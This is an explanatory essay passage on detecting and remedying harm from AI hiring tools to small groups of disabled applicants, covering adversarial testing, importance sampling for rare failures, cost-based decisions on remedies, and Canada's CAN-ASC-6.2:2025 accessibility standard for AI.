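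Suppose a screening tool advances a résumé, and a searcher then changes the résumé one detail at a time. The tool still advances it after the searcher changes the font and shortens the list of skills, but rejects it once the searcher adds six months of medical leave. The last two versions form a paired test, which the searcher can repeat on 100 other résumés.

Repeating the test on fresh résumés matters because a search can also find chance results. If a tool's decisions vary at random and a searcher tries 1,000 changes, some will by chance seem to cause a rejection. Fresh résumés give an unbiased test of the suspected cause. An auditor who finds a badly treated subgroup should check it on new data for the same reason.

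A failure found by adversarial search does not show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. It shows that the tool can reject a qualified person over medical leave, but the searcher chose that résumé because it seemed likely to fail. If 30 of a red team's 200 attempts succeed, the 15% success rate reflects the team's skill and choices, and users might encounter the problem once a day or once in ten years.

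### From found failures to a failure rate

Importance sampling can sometimes supply the missing frequency. The tester deliberately tests more of the cases that are likely to fail, then gives each one less weight to make up for it:

failure rate in real use = average over all tests of [failure × (case's probability in real use ÷ its probability in the test)]

Here "failure" is 1 if the system failed and 0 if it didn't.

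Suppose 0.2% of a product's sessions involve a screen reader. The tester runs 1,000 sessions and makes half of them screen reader sessions. Each screen reader session gets a weight of 0.002 ÷ 0.5, or 0.004, and each of the others gets 0.998 ÷ 0.5, or 1.996. If 300 of the 500 screen reader sessions fail and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 300 × 0.004 ÷ 1,000, or 0.12%. An ordinary sample of 1,000 sessions would contain about two screen reader sessions on average, and about 30% of such samples would contain no failures.

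For failures that involve screen readers, this estimate is about as precise as one from 620,000 ordinary sessions, but it is much less reliable for other failures. One failure among the other 500 sessions would have added 0.2 percentage points and more than doubled the estimate. By the rule of three, 500 sessions without a failure are consistent with a rate of up to 0.6%.

The tester must also know how common each kind of case is in real use. An anonymous survey could provide the share of applicants who use a screen reader. Human red teams seldom choose their attempts with known probabilities, so testers usually cannot reweight red-team results this way.

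In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested the method on events far rarer than these. They tried to estimate how often a random input would make a very small language model produce a particular word or piece of a word. The true probabilities, which they measured by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

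The importance sampling methods used the model's internal calculations to find which changes to an input made the rare target word more likely, and sampled such inputs more often. The other methods extrapolated from ordinary inputs. One recorded the model's internal values on these inputs, split each record into two parts, and recombined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which would produce the target word. Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was generally more accurate.

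Importance sampling needs to find some inputs that fail. If the search finds none, the estimate will probably be zero, however many failures exist elsewhere. Extrapolation, which developers use to forecast rare behavior from near misses, can give a positive estimate without any observed failures, but it depends on assumptions about the pattern it extends.

Schwarzer and Niekum raise a different objection, that provoking many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. This is a real concern for an AI agent that can act on outside systems, but it hardly applies to a memory game, where nobody loses a job because of a failed test session.

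### When a search finds nothing

A random sample without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate for the population it came from, but a search without failures does not, because the searcher did not draw cases at random. If a team tries 5,000 résumés with unusual gaps and layouts and finds no unfair rejections, it has good evidence about those gaps and layouts but almost none about whether a video interview system misreads facial paralysis.

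A search that finds no faults is more informative if the searchers record what they tried, including which disabilities, devices and time limits. They can also hide known faults in a copy of the tool and see how many a second team finds. If the second team finds eight of ten, it would probably catch most real faults of the same kinds. But the first team can only hide kinds of faults it has thought of. If nobody on it has used a screen reader, neither team may think to open the memory game with one.

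## Acting without a statistical finding

An employer often has to decide what to do about a hiring tool before anyone can prove that it harms a small group. Leaving the tool unchanged is also a decision, and if it is wrong, it mostly harms applicants. How much evidence the employer should wait for depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

### The cost of each mistake

A significance test at the 5% level limits false alarms, in which an employer acts against a fair tool, but it doesn't limit missed harms. With 20 blind applicants, the exact test misses a true impact ratio of 0.6 in 58% of cases and has a false alarm rate of 2%. The four-fifths rule misses the same ratio in 23% of cases and has a false alarm rate of 13%.

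Suppose 100 employers each have 20 blind applicants. At 20 of these employers, the tool lowers blind applicants' chance of advancing from 50% to 30%, and at the other 80 it treats them equally. Leaving a harmful tool unchanged costs applicants $100,000 in lost opportunities. An employer can remove the harm by replacing the tool for $60,000 or offering applicants a different test for $2,000. These figures are invented. The table shows the average cost per employer of the remedy plus any remaining harm.

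| When employers act | If the remedy costs $60,000 | If the remedy costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| After a significant result | $17,700 | $11,900 |
| When the impact ratio is below 0.8 | $20,100 | $5,100 |
| Always | $60,000 | $2,000 |

Waiting for a significant result is the best of these policies when the remedy is expensive. When it is cheap, employers should adopt it without waiting for any results. In general, a remedy is worth adopting when:

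probability of harm × cost of the harm it would prevent > cost of the remedy

The $2,000 remedy is therefore worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 2%, and the $60,000 remedy if it is above 60%.

A significance test doesn't give the probability that a tool is harmful. If 6 of an employer's 20 blind applicants advance, the result narrowly misses significance, but it is about five times as likely with a harmful tool as with a fair one. It therefore raises the probability that this employer's tool is harmful from 20% to 56%. An employer that insisted on significance would do nothing about a tool that was more likely harmful than not. Even if only one tool in 100 were harmful to begin with, the result would raise the probability to 5%, enough to justify the cheap remedy.

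The same reasoning applies to an employer with two blind applicants. Suppose a fifth of memory games shut out blind people and the rest treat them equally. If both applicants are rejected, the probability that the employer's game shuts out blind people rises from 20% to 50%. With the same costs as before, the employer should offer another test but not yet replace the game.

Employers pay for the remedy, but applicants bear most of the harm. An employer that counted only a tenth of the harm would need a 20% probability before spending $2,000, and would never spend $60,000. This is a good reason for regulators to set some of the rules.

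### Canada's standard for AI and disability

The fullest attempt to write down such rules is *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2:2025), a national standard from the Canadian federal agency Accessibility Standards Canada. A 17-member committee chaired by Jutta Treviranus drafted the standard, which covers organizations that develop, buy or use AI.

The standard defines statistical discrimination as the negative impact of statistical reasoning on people who are far from the average in the data. (Economists usually use the term for judging individuals by their group's average.) The standard treats this as a separate problem from unrepresentative data, because proportional representation can't fix it. If blind people are 0.2% of applicants and 0.2% of the data set, a model trained on that data would still learn almost everything from the other 99.8%.

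*Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), an earlier guide from Accessibility Standards Canada, describes hiring tools trained to find applicants who resemble an employer's past successful employees. Such a tool can reject a disabled applicant for being different, even if the employment records contain no errors.

The definition goes too far when it adds that statistical reasoning is "inaccurate or wrong for people who are not statistically average". Someone who uses a wheelchair may move in an unusual way but play a memory game like anyone else. More data can also help some people who are far from average. Recordings of people who stutter might improve speech recognition for others who stutter, although Treviranus's test of automated vehicles shows that extra data can make an error worse.

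The 2024 guide has a similar weakness. It claims that more accurate systems generalize less, but developers commonly measure accuracy on new cases to check whether a model generalizes. The guide is more convincing when it warns that people who rarely see a system fail may come to trust it, stop checking it carefully, and dismiss a disabled person's complaint as an anecdote.

### Measurement and uncertainty in the standard

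The standard requires organizations to report an AI system's performance separately for disabled people, but does not specify how finely to divide that group. The vendor of the memory game could report a single figure for all disabled applicants and no separate figure for blind applicants. A more detailed report might conflict with another requirement, that nobody be able to re-identify people in the data.

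The 2024 guide suggests another approach, which is to check how a system performs at every distance from the average. An employer could group applicants by how unusual their gameplay was and compare the groups' results, without asking anyone about a disability.

The standard forbids organizations from using "lack of quantifiable certainty" as a reason to postpone effective measures when serious or irreversible harm threatens disabled people. Another clause, which is not limited to serious harm, requires measures to prevent harm whether or not anyone can quantify the risk.

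The first of these rules closely follows the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. The Declaration refers to "cost-effective" measures, but the Canadian standard refers only to "effective" ones. Leaving out cost makes the rule stricter but less useful as a guide, because the same evidence may justify a $2,000 remedy but not a $60,000 one. The standard calls for setting thresholds for unacceptable risk together with disability organizations, but sets none itself.

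Organizations must also consider small harms that add up. If a disabled applicant's chance of passing each of five hiring stages is 10% lower than other applicants', each stage has an impact ratio of 0.90, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the applicant's chance of passing all five stages is 59% (0.9⁵) of other applicants'.

Clause 12.8 requires each organization to keep a public registry of harms, contested decisions, reported barriers and reports of inequitable treatment involving disabled people and AI. The registry must cover low-impact decisions as well as high-impact ones. A separate clause lets people contest decisions anonymously. It allows an organization to publish feedback about harm only with the person's consent and without identifying them.

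Such a registry could warn other employers that the memory game doesn't work with a screen reader. But the clause does not require organizations to report how many people used each system, which an incident database needs to test for over-representation. Organizations would also record complaints against themselves, which gives them a reason to record as few as possible. The standard anticipates a shared system covering all organizations that use AI, but until one exists, reports about the same product could be scattered across many registries.

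### Consent and an equivalent alternative

The standard's most useful protection for very small groups doesn't require measurement. An organization may not subject disabled people to AI-assisted decisions without their informed consent and access to an equivalent alternative. Disabled people can ask for a person who understands their needs to decide in place of the AI, supervise it, or make the final decision. A related clause extends the choice between AI and human decisions to everyone affected, including clients and employees, so an applicant could choose a human decision without disclosing a disability.

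An alternative is "equivalent" if it matches the AI process in availability, timeliness, cost and convenience. This definition does not cover the quality of the decision. A free interview on the same day could qualify even if the interviewer was prejudiced against blind people. A note elsewhere in the standard calls for an "equally effective" alternative, but notes do not create requirements.

An example in an annex shows why alternatives matter. It describes facial recognition data from 100,000 people, more than 90% of them without disabilities. The standard accepts the data for a system that helps flight attendants check passport photos, if a person can identify the traveler without delay. It rejects the same data for a system that controls entry to a building with no human oversight and no other way to get in. A person whose face the software can't recognize could still board the plane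 but would be locked out of the building.

### Little evidence of adoption

The standard is voluntary, and the agency cannot enforce it. The standard can still serve as a criterion for certification or purchasing, and the agency can recommend it to the responsible minister, according to Baker Botts' *Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence*.

Canada did adopt binding digital accessibility rules in the same month, but Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Accessible Canada Regulations* (2025) uses a different standard, EN 301 549. The requirements take effect in December 2027 and December 2028, according to the Government of Canada's *Direction on Information Communication Technologies Accessibility; towards regulatory implementation*. The Accessibility Commissioner of Canada (2026), who enforces the federal accessibility law, says they cover websites, public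 mobile apps and digital documents. They might require a bank to make a memory game on its website work with a screen reader, but they don't address whether video interview software scores an autistic applicant fairly. The commissioner's annual report does not mention the AI standard.

In its *2026 to 2027 Departmental Plan* (2026), Accessibility Standards Canada promises to encourage federal departments to use its standards. The agency hopes to see more references to them in organizations' accessibility plans, but its formal performance indicators count research used, standards, events and publications, not organizations that follow a standard. In March 2026, its board approved the scope of a new standard for generative and physical AI, according to the *Record of Decisions of the Board of Directors’ Regular Meeting* (2026). The board recorded no decision at that meeting to recommend the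 existing standard to the minister.

The CRTC (2026), Canada's telecommunications regulator, plans to assess how AI tools could harm disabled people and to write guidelines. An opinion piece in Canadian HR Reporter, *Does your hiring AI comply with accessibility law, not just privacy law?* (2026), presents the standard as a benchmark for employers that buy hiring tools. Neither source shows that anyone follows the standard or that disabled applicants fare better because of it. The standard is only a year old, so it is too early to conclude that it doesn't work.

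### Remedies that need no group finding

Employers can use the standard's main idea without adopting the rest. Several remedies can help a blind applicant even without proof that blind applicants as a group do worse.

The simplest option is accommodation on request, which the law often requires. It costs little when few people ask, but applicants need to know what the screening involves. In Ontario, employers must tell applicants that accommodation is available, and since January 2026 those with at least 25 employees must generally disclose in job postings that they use AI to screen applicants. As Canadian HR Reporter points out, disclosure doesn't make a tool accessible. A blind applicant who reads only that an employer uses "AI" wouldn't know that the test consists of pictures. The employer could instead explain that applicants will match pictures on a screen under a time limit, and describe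 the alternative.

Offering everyone a choice of tests removes the need to ask. The employer in the running example could let all applicants choose between the memory game and questions about a recorded phone call, with captions available. The two pass marks would have to be comparable, because a harder phone test would still put blind applicants at a disadvantage, and most people would choose an easier one. The employer could give both tests to volunteers who can see and hear, then choose pass marks that let the same share of them pass each test. This assumes that both tests measure memory equally well for blind people, so blind volunteers should try the phone test too.

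Human review can help people who neither ask for an accommodation nor choose another test. Software could flag unusual records, such as a game in which the player never selected a card. Suppose it flags 100 applicants, including all 20 who are blind. At 15 minutes each, a reviewer could contact all 100 in 25 hours and offer another test to anyone who had trouble. A reviewer who saw only the zero scores would probably confirm the rejections. Flagging also misses people whose results look ordinary, such as an applicant whose video score was slightly low because the software misread their face.

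Sarah Bana, a researcher on the pymetrics study, recommends advancing a small random sample of applicants the algorithm would have rejected and tracking their performance, according to HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. Employers normally don't learn how rejected applicants would have done. If those in the sample do as well as other hires, the tool is turning away good candidates for no benefit. Employers would also need to link screening records to performance data, which Bana says they usually keep separately.

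A random sample is much better for evaluating the whole tool than for helping a small group. The memory game rejects 5,010 people, of whom 20 are blind. A random sample of 100 would include 0.4 blind people on average, and about two thirds of such samples would include none. Evaluating the whole tool also takes a fairly large sample. If 60% of ordinary hires perform well but only 50% of the rejected group would, an employer would need to hire about 200 people from the rejected group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

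The employer could instead sample unusual applicants more heavily. If it took 25 people from the 100 flagged records and 75 from the other rejected applicants, the sample would include five blind people on average. It could still estimate how all rejected applicants would perform by giving the flagged people less weight. The 2024 guide from Accessibility Standards Canada similarly suggests using algorithms that look for candidates who differ from current employees. In either case, evaluators shouldn't know why these candidates advanced, because they might then expect them to fail.

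### Cost, consistency and the burden of asking

These remedies can be expensive for small employers. A $2,000 alternative test costs $100 per blind applicant if an employer has 20 blind applicants, but $1,000 per applicant if it has two. If ten employers with two blind applicants each use the same game, the vendor could develop one alternative for all of them, which would bring the cost back to $100 per applicant. Human decisions take more staff time as more people choose them. If 5% of 10,000 applicants asked for a half-hour interview, the interviews would take 250 hours of staff time.

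Human reviewers may also reach different decisions about similar applicants. Employers can reduce this by asking everyone the same questions, scoring answers against a written guide, and having a second person score some of the interviews. Some inconsistency may be worth accepting, because the memory game rejects every blind applicant.

People who have to ask for an alternative may have to explain their disability to dozens of employers and risk discrimination each time. Employers may not notice this burden. Giving everyone the choice helps, but an applicant's choice can still suggest that they have a disability. If all 20 blind applicants and 1% of the others choose the phone test, about 17% of the people taking it are blind, compared with 0.2% of all applicants. The employer should hide which test each applicant took from the people who make later decisions.

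A human alternative can also be worse than the software. It might be slower, so that the job is filled before the interview, or the interviewer might be prejudiced. Comparing selection rates would run into the same problem of small numbers. The employer can more easily check that both routes have the same deadline, ask about the same skills and lead to the same next stage.

### When the replacement is worse

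Acting on weak evidence can lead an employer to replace a tool with a worse one. Suppose the employer drops the memory game and has recruiters choose applicants from their résumés. Suppose recruiters advance disabled applicants 26% less often than others, the gap Ameri and colleagues found in responses to job applications. If recruiters advance half of the other applicants, they would advance 37% of disabled applicants.

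| Process | Blind applicants who advance, of 20 | Other disabled applicants who advance, of 180 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory game only | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Recruiters only | 7 | 67 | 74 |
| Memory game, with a fair alternative for blind applicants | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Replacing the game would help seven blind applicants, but 23 other disabled applicants would lose their chance. Adding an alternative to the game would help blind applicants more than replacing it, without harming the others. The result would be different if the recruiters were fair or the game had other faults, so the employer should examine the replacement as carefully as the game.

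The Canadian standard doesn't fully deal with this problem. It requires an organization to halt an AI system if its performance declines so far that it no longer meets the accessibility or equity criteria, whether or not the replacement would be better. Another clause is more flexible and allows an alternative that avoids the harm. The rule about uncertainty could support either keeping or withdrawing a tool, because withdrawing it may also cause serious harm that nobody has measured.

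Regulators can avoid much of this difficulty by matching their demands to the evidence. They could require every employer to describe its tests in advance, offer an alternative and pay disabled people to try the tools, since these measures are fairly cheap and rarely make anyone worse off. They could inspect a tool after a credible complaint, and set a deadline for repairs once a barrier is confirmed. Suspending a tool makes most sense when it has a serious fault that no alternative can get around and the process replacing it is likely to be better.
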